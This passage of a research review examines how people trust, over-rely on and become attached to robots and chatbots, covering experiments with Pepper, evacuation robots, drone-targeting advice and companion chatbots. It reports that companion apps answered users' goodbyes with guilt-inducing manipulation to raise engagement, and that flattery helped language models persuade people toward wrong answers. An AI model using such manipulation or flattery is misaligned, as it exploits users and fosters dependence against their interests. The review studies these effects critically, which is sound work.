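Kim and colleagues also conclude that the robot fell short in logical communication. The same model wrote the replies for all three agents, so Pepper's body can't have made the model reason less well. Pepper suggested taking a baking tray on a ski trip and skiing on it, and the model could have written the same thing in the text chat. But a bad or long-winded answer was harder to deal with when Pepper spoke it. In the text chat, people could skim the answer and look back at earlier suggestions, whereas with Pepper they had to wait for it to finish. One person could not remember afterwards what it had said.

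This matters for over-reliance because people need to remember an answer to notice that a later one contradicts it. It also fits the poor recall in Powers and colleagues' experiment, but reading can't explain the difference there because the drawn agents spoke too. Showing a transcript on Pepper's tablet might give people some of the benefits of text while keeping the robot.

Fluent speech may also have made people expect more of Pepper's body. Five of the participants making drinks wanted it to demonstrate the steps with its arms, and one found it "kind of creepy" that such good speech came with random movements. The researchers attribute these expectations mainly to the language model. They can't be sure, because they did not test a scripted Pepper, and people might expect any robot with arms to use them.

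Four of the people writing stories felt uncomfortable with the robot. It kept looking at them and making small movements while it waited for their next sentence, so they felt they had to answer quickly. "I thought more when I was using the text," one said. Another was embarrassed to have ideas in front of the robot and worried that it might remember those ideas. The same fear of being judged could explain why people told Pearl less about their bad behaviour.

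A current model should make fewer suggestions like the baking tray, but better answers would not make the robot's gaze less distracting. People who found an older model intimidatingly clever might also feel more pressure with a newer one.

### Why the results differ

The apparent benefit of a body depends partly on what the robot is compared with. In Kim and colleagues' study, Pepper benefited from comparison with a voice agent that gave no visible sign of when it was listening, but was at a disadvantage against a text chat, which had no speech recogniser to mishear people. Haresamudram and colleagues gave both a speaker and a robot lights to show whether they were listening or speaking, and had both complete the same task successfully. With these practical differences removed, any difference in trust was too small to detect.

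How useful a body is also depends on the task. It helps more when someone needs both hands free or wants company than when they need to compare options, think quietly or admit something embarrassing. Powers and colleagues recommended a screen agent for information kiosks and personal questions, and a physical robot for companionship. Care robots are a harder case because they often have to do all three. A robot that reminds someone to take medicine may need to be good company, get an honest answer about missed doses and give instructions that the person will remember.

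Deng and colleagues suspect that the robot's role matters too, since people may respond differently to an instructor, an equal and an assistant. In their review, they classified the experiments by task and role and found that neutral and unfavourable results tended to cluster in particular categories. But there were so few unfavourable results that the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Researchers also reach different answers because they measure different things. Powers and colleagues describe an experiment by Yamato and colleagues in which a small robot rabbit and an animated rabbit recommended names for colours. People felt closer to the robot, but the animated rabbit had more influence on the names they chose. Deng and colleagues describe the reverse in a study by Segura and colleagues, where people chose to interact with a robot more often than with its virtual version but did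 not rate it any higher. A robot's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its influence, and neither measure shows whether people can tell its good advice from its bad.

Small samples make all of these differences harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues' questionnaire scores varied widely, and with 32 people they could easily have missed a real benefit of the robot. Their null result is much weaker evidence than Haresamudram and colleagues' result from 785 people, but it comes from live conversations with a language model, while the larger study used scripted videos. With only 20 or 30 people, an effect also has to look large to reach statistical significance, so the favourable results in the older reviews probably exaggerate how much a body helps.

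## What people do when the robot is wrong

People trust a robot less after watching it fail. They also often follow a robot's wrong instructions, sometimes minutes after seeing such a failure. Researchers have good evidence for both effects, mostly from separate experiments. How people respond seems to depend a lot on whether they can tell that advice is bad when they have to act on it, though emergencies don't fit this pattern well.

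### Pepper starts making mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, measured trust in the robot Pepper using questionnaires, people's decisions, brain activity and a hormone in their saliva. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper. For half of them, it made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while it listened. For the other half, it stayed still. A hidden operator ran both versions from the same script.

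Each man had three rounds with Pepper. A round began with four minutes of chat about a subject such as travel or superpowers. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Finally, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could change his ranking. In the first two rounds, Pepper stayed on topic and gave sensible reasons. In the third, it interrupted, asked the man to repeat himself, made irrelevant remarks and gave nonsensical reasons for its choices.

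In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, people changed their decisions to match Pepper's suggestions less than half as often once the robot began making mistakes. Reported trust dropped sharply in both groups, so a lively manner did not prevent the loss.

Some of this drop in influence is good judgement, since people should give way to sensible arguments and ignore silly ones. The experiment can't separate that from a general loss of trust, because Pepper did not go back to giving good arguments after its bad round. There is also no right way to rank paintings, so the decisions don't show whether anyone ended up with a worse answer.

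### What the gestures changed

Published accounts differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust than the motionless one. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive version fell faster and further. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), an article for a general audience by members of the research team, makes the same claim in its headline, but its text is more careful. They write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled those errors.

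To measure this, the researchers put a sensor on each man's forehead that tracks oxygen levels in the front of the brain. When the expressive robot misbehaved, activity rose in two regions. One helps people notice that something has broken their expectations, and the other helps them work out what someone else intends. The two regions also began to work together more closely. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found a chain of associations:

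closer coupling of the two regions → more oxytocin → lower trust → less influence on decisions

Oxytocin is usually associated with bonding, so the researchers expected levels of the hormone to fall when the robot let people down. They now suggest that it acts as a warning signal in this situation. The chain of effects appeared only in the men who met the expressive robot. The researchers think people see a motionless robot's mistake as a glitch, but the same mistake from an animated robot as something closer to rudeness.

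The evidence for that idea is thin. With about 25 men in each group, a chain can easily show up in one group and not the other by chance. The arrows are also statistical associations, so they don't prove that the hormone lowered anyone's trust. Even the basic oxytocin result differs between accounts. Drexel University reports that oxytocin rose with both versions of the robot, while Ayaz and colleagues describe the rise only for the expressive one.

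The mistakes came in the last round of a long session, when people may also have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues report further analyses in which the order varied, and these gave weak support for the same result. All the participants were men, and they all met the same model of robot. A person chose Pepper's lines and its mouth does not move, so the experiment did not test the effects of language models or lip movement.

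Krueger concludes that a charming robot "pays a steeper price than a plain one" for its mistakes. But reported trust fell sharply in both groups, so the results better support the advice of a colleague, Ewart de Visser, that reliability has to come first.

### Apologies and sad faces

Ayaz and colleagues next want to test whether a robot can regain trust by apologising. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had already tried this with 30 people and a four-legged robot in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*. In one task, people built a small wall of foam bricks and sent the robot to fetch missing bricks. In the other, the robot went to a storage area to count the remaining bricks. After a success, it displayed a glad face and confirmed it had finished. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

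Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire several times during each task. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. After the robot apologized, participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. With a 44% recovery, a rating that had fallen from 80 to 60 would rise to about 69.

The researchers measured each person's trust before and after the robot apologized, but did not compare them with people who got no apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the annoyance wore off. The robot also used its face and voice together, so it's unclear which helped. The researchers report that the recovery was most durable among people in their mid-twenties, but with 30 participants in total, each age group was very small.

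Ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated recovered most, ratings of its competence recovered partly, and ratings of its autonomy recovered least. This order is roughly right, because an apology is evidence of politeness rather than of improved counting. But it is odd that competence ratings recovered at all, since a robot that looks sorry is no more likely to count the bricks correctly next time. People who feel better about the robot may also stop checking its counts.

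Other experiments conflict on how much a good reaction to a mistake helps. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, describe one in which a robot made an obvious error and then reacted with humanlike emotion in its face and voice. People rated it as more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error, apparently because noticing the mistake made the robot seem intelligent. By contrast, *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* compared correct and faulty behaviour in two kinds of robot and found that people consistently trusted and enjoyed the correct robots more.

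Differences in method may explain part of this conflict. In the politeness experiment, every participant saw every version, which makes a failure stand out against a success. Someone who has met only one robot has no such comparison. Errors also did more harm when the machine was a robot arm than when it was a robot that moved around.

### Following a robot past the exit

The best-known evidence that people follow faulty robots comes from a mock building fire at Georgia Tech. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes how people followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" after it had proved unreliable, some of them even after the researchers had told them it had broken down.

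According to the technology blog Ubergizmo (2016), 26 of 30 participants followed the robot. Of the other four, two stayed in the room and the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, so apparently nobody ignored the robot and found their own way out. Paul Robinette, the graduate student behind the experiment, had expected people to distrust the robot and thought the team would have to prove it was trustworthy.

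A virtual reality experiment published in 2026 by the University of California, Merced, suggests that people haven't become much warier since. Nearly three in five participants followed a robot into simulated mortal danger after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes (Turlock Journal, *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*).

The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) gives more detail. About 300 students wore headsets that showed a detailed copy of the real laboratory. The robot took a wrong turn twice while guiding them and admitted it each time. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater blew hot air, while in the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass. When the robot said this was an emergency and told the students to follow it,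 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

Of the students guided by a humanoid robot, 69% followed it into danger, compared with 49% of those guided by a robot that didn't look human. Students who liked robots were also more likely to follow.

When the robot lost power and stopped giving directions, every student escaped or hid, so they knew how to reach safety and weren't treating the exercise as a joke. But the result would also make sense if students who followed the robot were just obeying the researchers, which would be less alarming. In an experiment, a robot that says "follow me" can sound like the researchers' next instruction, and people who volunteer for experiments tend to do as they are asked. With the robot off, there was no instruction to obey. The students were also wearing headsets and knew that the fire couldn't burn them.

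Virtual reality lets researchers stage threats that would be unsafe or unethical in real life. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of scenarios for this purpose, after earlier work in which people had followed a faulty robot. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an evacuation study in matched physical and virtual buildings. In both, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then headed for a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a familiar one nearby. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were similar in the two buildings. Virtual reality therefore seems a good substitute for a staged drill, though a drill is not quite the same as a real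 fire.

It is still puzzling that two visible mistakes deterred the students so little, when Pepper lost more than half its influence after a round of bad behaviour. The Merced researchers think that severe stress narrows people's attention and strengthens the urge to stay with others, and that this urge becomes a trap once people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. Another difference is that the men had Pepper's nonsensical reasons in front of them as they decided, while the guide robot's wrong turns were in the past and it gave no reasons that anyone could fault.

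### Advice about whether to kill

Holbrook and colleagues studied wrong advice that people could not check. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 targets. For each target, they saw eight grey images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and people said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, people answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

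The robot's advice was random, although participants didn't know this. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. The researchers had also reminded them that an error could mean the suffering and death of children, and participants said they took the task seriously. They didn't find out during the task whether their answers were right.

People kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed, but switched 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers had been 72.1% correct, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%, only slightly better than chance. In 61.9% of these cases, they also reversed the decision about whether to fire that their first answer implied.

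These figures allow a rough estimate of how well people told good advice from bad. When the robot disagreed with a correct answer its advice was wrong, and when it disagreed with an incorrect answer its advice was right. Because the advice was random, about 72.1% of its disagreements should have been wrong and 27.9% right. Let w be the share of wrong advice that people followed and c the share of correct advice:

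switches: 0.721w + 0.279c = 0.583

correct final answers: 0.721(1 − w) + 0.279c = 0.538

Solving the two equations shows that people followed about 53% of the robot's wrong advice (w ≈ 0.53) and 72% of its correct advice (c ≈ 0.72). Calibrated trust, the difference between the two rates, is therefore about 0.19, so people had some ability to recognise when the robot was right.

Those who switched had been less sure of their first answer (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept it (66). It is sensible to listen to a second opinion when you think you are guessing, but people were better at the task than they thought, with an average confidence of 55 and an accuracy of 72%. When people underrate their own judgement, a robot that disagrees with them can lead them to give up many correct answers, even if it is not very persuasive.

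People also became about 16% more confident after the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Similarly, in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, an uninformative sign of agreement made people more willing to follow advice.

Half of the participants saw a life-size humanoid robot called RoboThespian, which stood in the room and used facial expressions and gestures. The others saw a projection of similar height. Participants rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86), and people who thought the robot intelligent followed it more. Yet its presence had no detectable effect on how often people changed their answers or their decisions to fire. In Bainbridge and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people complied more with odd requests, such as throwing away a book, when the robot was in the room. Physical presence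 may matter more for favours like this than for questions of fact, such as identifying a target.

Holbrook and colleagues suspected that their robot's physical presence could add little because both versions were already so humanlike. In a second experiment, they therefore varied how humanlike a virtual robot was. People trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one. But they usually reversed their decisions when the robot disagreed with them, whichever version they saw, so removing the humanlike features would have prevented only a little of the over-reliance.

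The robot spoke from a set of prepared phrases, and the researchers did not compare it with a human adviser or text on a screen. People who are unsure may be just as willing to follow any confident adviser, so the effect may not depend on the adviser being a robot.

### Wrong advice from a language model

Chatbots can argue for a wrong answer at length, unlike a robot with prepared phrases, though they have no body. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people learn to ignore a language model with a bad record. In the first, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a model, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

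The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. The fifth conversation, in which it could argue for either the right or the wrong answer, tested whether this record made a difference. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation in this experiment, but not in the second experiment.

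| | Persuaded by a model with a perfect record | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people quickly learned which model was reliable. Without it, the model that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People without feedback could not tell which model was reliable, even though they talked for several minutes about each question and could probe the model's reasoning. People tended to rely on the model from the start and stopped only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

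Wrong answers convinced far more people when a model discussed the question than when the answers were simply presented as correct. In the fourth experiment, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Arguing for the truth helped only when people were already confident in their own answer. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were best at resisting persuasion.

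The researchers chose questions that people find difficult. In a trial run, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so most had no firm knowledge with which to judge the model's argument. People would presumably be harder to mislead about something they know well. A good current model is rarely wrong five times in a row, so a real user would see fewer errors than these students did, but would also have fewer chances to learn where the model is weak.

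How soon people find out that a home robot is wrong depends on what they ask it. Someone who asks for a song knows immediately if the robot plays the wrong one, but someone who gets bad advice about diet may not find out for years, if ever. Playing many songs correctly could even make the robot's dietary advice more convincing, though Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust carries over from one kind of question to another.

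Warnings are a common remedy for over-reliance, but they tend to make people rely less on all advice, right or wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people solved logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures, first alone and then again after receiving a language model's advice. The researchers tested three remedies: a disclaimer, highlighting of the parts the model was unsure about, and advice that left the answer implicit. These reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people rely on the model more appropriately. In some cases, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

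Giving people a way to check answers has a similar limit, because they have to decide to use it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly, and access to the web. When asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the wrong version of the chatbot's reply named a kind of mosquito instead of a tigress from Champawat. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and their existing opinion of chatbots predicted this better than anything about the answer itself did.

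People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The questions were obscure and worth only ten pence each, so people had little reason to make an effort. Someone deciding whether to take a second dose of medicine would have more reason to check, but may find it much harder if they have poor eyesight or no computer.

### Friendly and official advisers

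Yazan and colleagues also gave half of their participants a chatbot with a warm manner and the other half a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. This is worrying because companion robots are usually designed to be warm, although the result comes from text on a screen.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) also found that a friendly style can encourage over-reliance. The study involved 61 women health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who advise families about pregnancy, newborn babies and vaccination. They compared four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that gave the same health information in different styles. One was neutral, one described what most health workers do, one told stories as a fellow health worker, and one spoke formally for the health department.

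The women liked the storytelling colleague best of the chatbots and the official voice least. But they often trusted the colleague even when its advice was wrong, and they were better at telling good advice from bad when it came in the official voice. Anyone choosing a chatbot by the women's preferences would have chosen the one whose mistakes they were more likely to accept.

Wadhwa and colleagues explain that the bureaucratic tone made the women pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. The difference between the two voices grew when official rules clashed with what families would accept. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the listener's training. These women knew the health department's rules and could notice when advice in the official voice got them wrong, whereas a patient without that training might just obey it. The sample was also small, and the women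 were judging advice in set scenarios, not treating patients.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes experiments there by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, which suggest that people like humanlike AI agents more but obey robotic-sounding ones more. This complicates the case for making a robot sound official, or at least less human.

Scott-Sharoni ran four experiments. In a trivia quiz, people who found the agent more humanlike changed their answers less often after seeing its response. In the second experiment, a voice agent gave its view on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People preferred the humanlike voice but listened more to the robotic one. In a game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, people cooperated less and less with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. In a simulated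 self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either agent.

The proposed explanation is automation bias, a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. This is plausible for a trivia quiz, where a machine's memory is an advantage. But following advice more often helps only when the advice is right, and the university's account does not report results for right and wrong advice separately, so a robotic voice could reduce under-reliance, increase over-reliance or do both.

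Scott-Sharoni's results also conflict with several others. The humanoid guide led more students into danger than the machine-like one, people trusted Holbrook and colleagues' most humanlike robot slightly more, and they agreed more with the warm chatbot's errors. One reason may be that "humanlike" meant a body shape in some experiments and a tone of voice in others. Another may be the task, since people want a reliable source when they have a factual question but somebody to follow when they are in a smoke-filled corridor. No experiment has varied the robot's manner and the type of task together, so this is a guess. On present evidence, designers can't rely on either a friendly or a mechanical manner to stop people following bad advice.

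### A language model, a robot and wrong advice

No published experiment appears to have combined a language model, a physical robot and deliberately wrong advice.

| Study | Physical robot | Language model wrote the words | Deliberately bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topoglu and colleagues | yes | no | yes, in the last round |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | yes | no | yes |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | for half of the participants | no | yes, at random |
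| Jones and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Heron and Lau | yes | yes | no |

The last study in the table is probably the closest to the missing experiment. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, left people alone in a room with Misty II, a mobile robot that can show facial expressions. Misty used a language model and had no hidden operator. People worked with it on two puzzles about the disappearance of another robot. In one, they had to find the culprit among 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions of Misty, which knew the answer. In the other, they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location. Misty could not see the logs and could only suggest general ways to read them.

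With some participants, the robot Misty only answered questions. With others, it also offered help when they seemed stuck, acknowledged their frustration and encouraged them. Participants who had the more responsive version trusted the robot more afterwards if it could understand their speech reasonably well. They did not solve the puzzles more accurately, so the supportive manner raised trust without any sign, at least on these tasks, that people had more reason to trust the robot.

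The study was a small pilot, and because some people dropped out, the researchers could not keep the assignment to groups fully random. As communication got worse, the trust advantage shrank and the ratings became harder to interpret, because a low score might mean that someone judged Misty's help to be poor or only that the robot kept mishearing them.

A language model's unpredictability is no longer a good reason to avoid the missing experiment. Jones and colleagues let the model word each reply differently but controlled its advice by telling it which answer to defend. Researchers could give the same instruction to a model in a robot with a moving face, in a robot with a still face and on a phone. They would also have to record every misheard word and long pause. Otherwise, if a robot's interruptions irritated people into ignoring everything it said, researchers might conclude that the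 robot had protected them from bad advice.

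## Engagement over weeks, attachment and dependence

Most people in the experiments so far met the robot only once. A companion robot at home has to stay interesting for months, and the longer it does, the more attached its owner may become. Few long-term studies have used robots that run on a language model, so much of the evidence on attachment comes from chatbots.

### Measuring engagement

The usual measures of engagement (length of conversation, gaze, return visits and ratings) can all mislead. A conversation may last longer because the robot is slow. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues' Pepper, for example, took an average of nine seconds to answer young adults. People may stare at a robot because it fascinates them or because its head has just jerked. They may also generously rate a robot they would never choose to use again.

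A session can run long because the robot makes it hard to leave. Some people kept talking to Pineda and colleagues' robot arm because it kept asking them questions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as making users feel guilty. The tactics increased engagement, but people weren't necessarily enjoying themselves more.

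Voluntary return is better evidence of engagement, but few studies can measure it. Researchers usually book participants in advance and often pay them, so attendance mainly reflects these arrangements rather than interest in the robot. A better test would be to leave the robot in people's homes, without requiring them to use it, and record whether they still do after three months.

Novelty usually makes the results of short studies too favourable, but it can also hide a robot's strengths if people need time to get used to the robot. In Pinto-Bernal and colleagues' study, all seven older participants had fewer interruptions in their second conversation than in their first.

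In *First impressions of a humanoid social robot with natural language capabilities*, Herath, Busby Grant and colleagues (2025) let visitors to an innovation festival talk to a Pepper robot connected to ChatGPT and collected feedback from 88 of them. Reactions were mixed, and visitors commented on Pepper's body and movements and on the social rituals they expected from it. This is useful evidence of first impressions outside a laboratory, although people at an innovation festival are probably keener on new technology than most. Because the study covered a single encounter, it can't show whether people would want to talk to the robot again.

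### Four weekly conversations

*Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025) followed 13 students who each talked to an Ameca, a humanoid robot with a highly expressive face, once a week for four weeks. The robot's language model, a version of Flan-T5-Large, had fewer than a billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own equipment. After each session, the software saved a summary of the conversation for the robot to refer to next time.

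| Average | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement rating | 3.79 | 3.90 | 4.15 | 4.12 |
| Length of conversation (minutes) | 20.0 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Student's turns | 30.6 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| Personal details detected | 11.4 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 11.9 |

The students' engagement ratings did not change significantly, but by the third session their conversations were 39% shorter. Boredom is one possible reason. The researchers also noticed slow replies and speech recognition errors. In the third session, they had the robot start changing the subject when a topic lasted more than six turns, and in the fourth, it told students that this was their last conversation and asked how their lectures were going. The study can't separate the effect of fading novelty from the effects of these changes.

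Familiarity made Ameca seem much more lifelike, with its average rating rising from 3.08 to 4.85 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how disturbing it was hardly changed (from 3.85 to 3.62), but students in Kang and colleagues' study found the robot Nadine less creepy after only six minutes. The students rated Nadine immediately after talking to it, whereas participants rated Ameca before each session, when any good mood from the previous week's conversation had probably faded.

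With 13 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change between two sessions only if the change is large, about 0.85 standard deviations. The steady ratings therefore suggest that engagement did not collapse, but the study could have missed a moderate decline. Two other students dropped out and are not in the results, which may make the averages look better. A study this small can show that people will tolerate such a robot for four sessions and identify what annoys them. Some participants said the robot stuck to one topic, and one compared it to talking to a child of four or five. The sample is too small to establish that engagement lasts or which people benefit. A much better language model might also produce different results.

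### Two weeks with a robot dinosaur

In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (Baisch and Kolling, 2026), 29 older people kept Pleo, a robot dinosaur, at home or in their nursing home. Pleo behaves like a pet and does not hold conversations. Participants recorded how much they used it each day, which comes closer to measuring voluntary use than scheduled sessions do.

Most people used Pleo slightly less as time passed, though individuals varied widely. Some measures of acceptance had fallen after two weeks, particularly among people with little social support. Baisch and Kolling call this paradoxical, because such robots are mainly meant to help lonely people. They suggest that interacting with a machine may make people more aware of their loneliness.

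Disappointment would also explain the result, because people who felt they lacked company were more accepting of Pleo at first and so may have expected more of it. The study had no comparison group, and its measures of loneliness did not explain why some people's use fell more than others'. The result is a reason not to assume that the loneliest people will benefit most, but it is weak evidence about robots that can talk.

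### How attachment may form

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. A companion that runs on a language model can easily give this impression because it answers everything people say, rarely criticises them and is available at any hour. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) quote the phrase "always patient, always present" from advertising for children's robots.

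Disclosure may strengthen the attachment. People tell a companion more if it seems not to judge them, and a robot with a memory can mention those details later. It then appears to know them, which may encourage them to reveal more:

disclosure → remembered details → feeling known → more disclosure

This loop is plausible, but memory may matter less in it than designers expect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some, chosen at random, had a version that could draw on their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the version without it. Memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points out of 100), but did not make it more likeable or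 engaging.

Friendly chatbots also seemed to remember more than they did. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a friendly version rated their conversations 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold version did. This adds to the doubt about whether memory increased trust in Pinto-Bernal and colleagues' Pepper robot.

People can also stay attached to a robot after they stop using it. Yang and colleagues describe a four-year study of 19 families who had a robot that read with their children. Eighteen kept the robot after the children had outgrown it, and families went on charging and displaying it. Counting reading sessions would not have revealed this attachment.

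### Telling a robot more over time

The four-session study of students cites research by Laban and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a social robot, and felt better, as they talked to it repeatedly. The students showed no clear increase in disclosure. They revealed fewer personal details in the third session, but they also took fewer turns, and the rate stayed between 3.5 and 4.1 details per ten turns in every session. These counts are rough because the software that produced them was trained partly on labels from a classifier that was only 66% accurate.

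*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports a study of disclosure in which caregivers talked over video calls to a Pepper robot while a hidden operator triggered questions written in advance. Because the questions were scripted, any increase in disclosure can't be due to a language model asking good follow-up questions. But the study can't show how much people would reveal to a model that does ask them, and the robot was not in the room with the caregivers. Powers and colleagues found that people said less about their bad behaviour to a robot than to a drawn agent, so a body doesn't necessarily encourage disclosure.

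### Trials of companion chatbots

The best evidence on loneliness and dependence comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to different chatbots or to another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to either text the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

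People who wanted company at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had a more positive effect on their relationships. Their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health showed no such pattern, so the reported benefit may have reflected their enthusiasm for the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, four weeks after the experiment, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for most people, though the games were popular and had a new puzzle every day.

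*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. One group typed, another talked to a neutral voice and a third talked to a more emotionally expressive one. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

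In the main analysis, people who used the voices ended up very slightly less lonely (by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5) than those who typed. This analysis adjusted for daily use, which can distort the estimated effect because the voices themselves increased use (to 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text). A separate week-by-week analysis in the paper found no significant effect of voice, so there is no good reason to think that a voice protects people from loneliness.

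People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because people chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall.

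### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues did control how friendly their chatbot was. They found a direction in the internal calculations of Llama 3.1, an open language model, that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this direction made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal:

adjusted hidden state = hidden state + λ × relationship-seeking direction

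Liu and colleagues used a similar direction to read emotional tone and move a robot's face. Kirk and colleagues used theirs to change what the model wrote, making five versions with λ from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). The moderately warm version, at 0.5, was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. The warmest version put some people off.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired slightly of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. A study with a single session would have greatly overestimated the value of warmth.

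Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People with a warm version reported 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and this sadness rose most in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. Yet they felt less and less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction.

At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Participants were about twice as likely to do this as people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. Some may have done so out of politeness, but those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

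The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. About a quarter of people would fit that description if liking and sadness changed at random, so the comparison between chatbot versions is more informative. It suggests one additional case for every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate was one for every 11.

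This warmth did not detectably improve emotional health or social connection after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). The difference is too small to matter much to one person, but it doesn't support the idea that confiding in a general-purpose chatbot for a month makes people feel better.

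### Would a robot have the same effects?

None of these trials used a robot, and a body could change the results in either direction. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that physical presence deepens emotional bonds. But people can carry a chatbot everywhere, while a robot usually stays in one room and often takes several seconds to answer, which may reduce heavy use.

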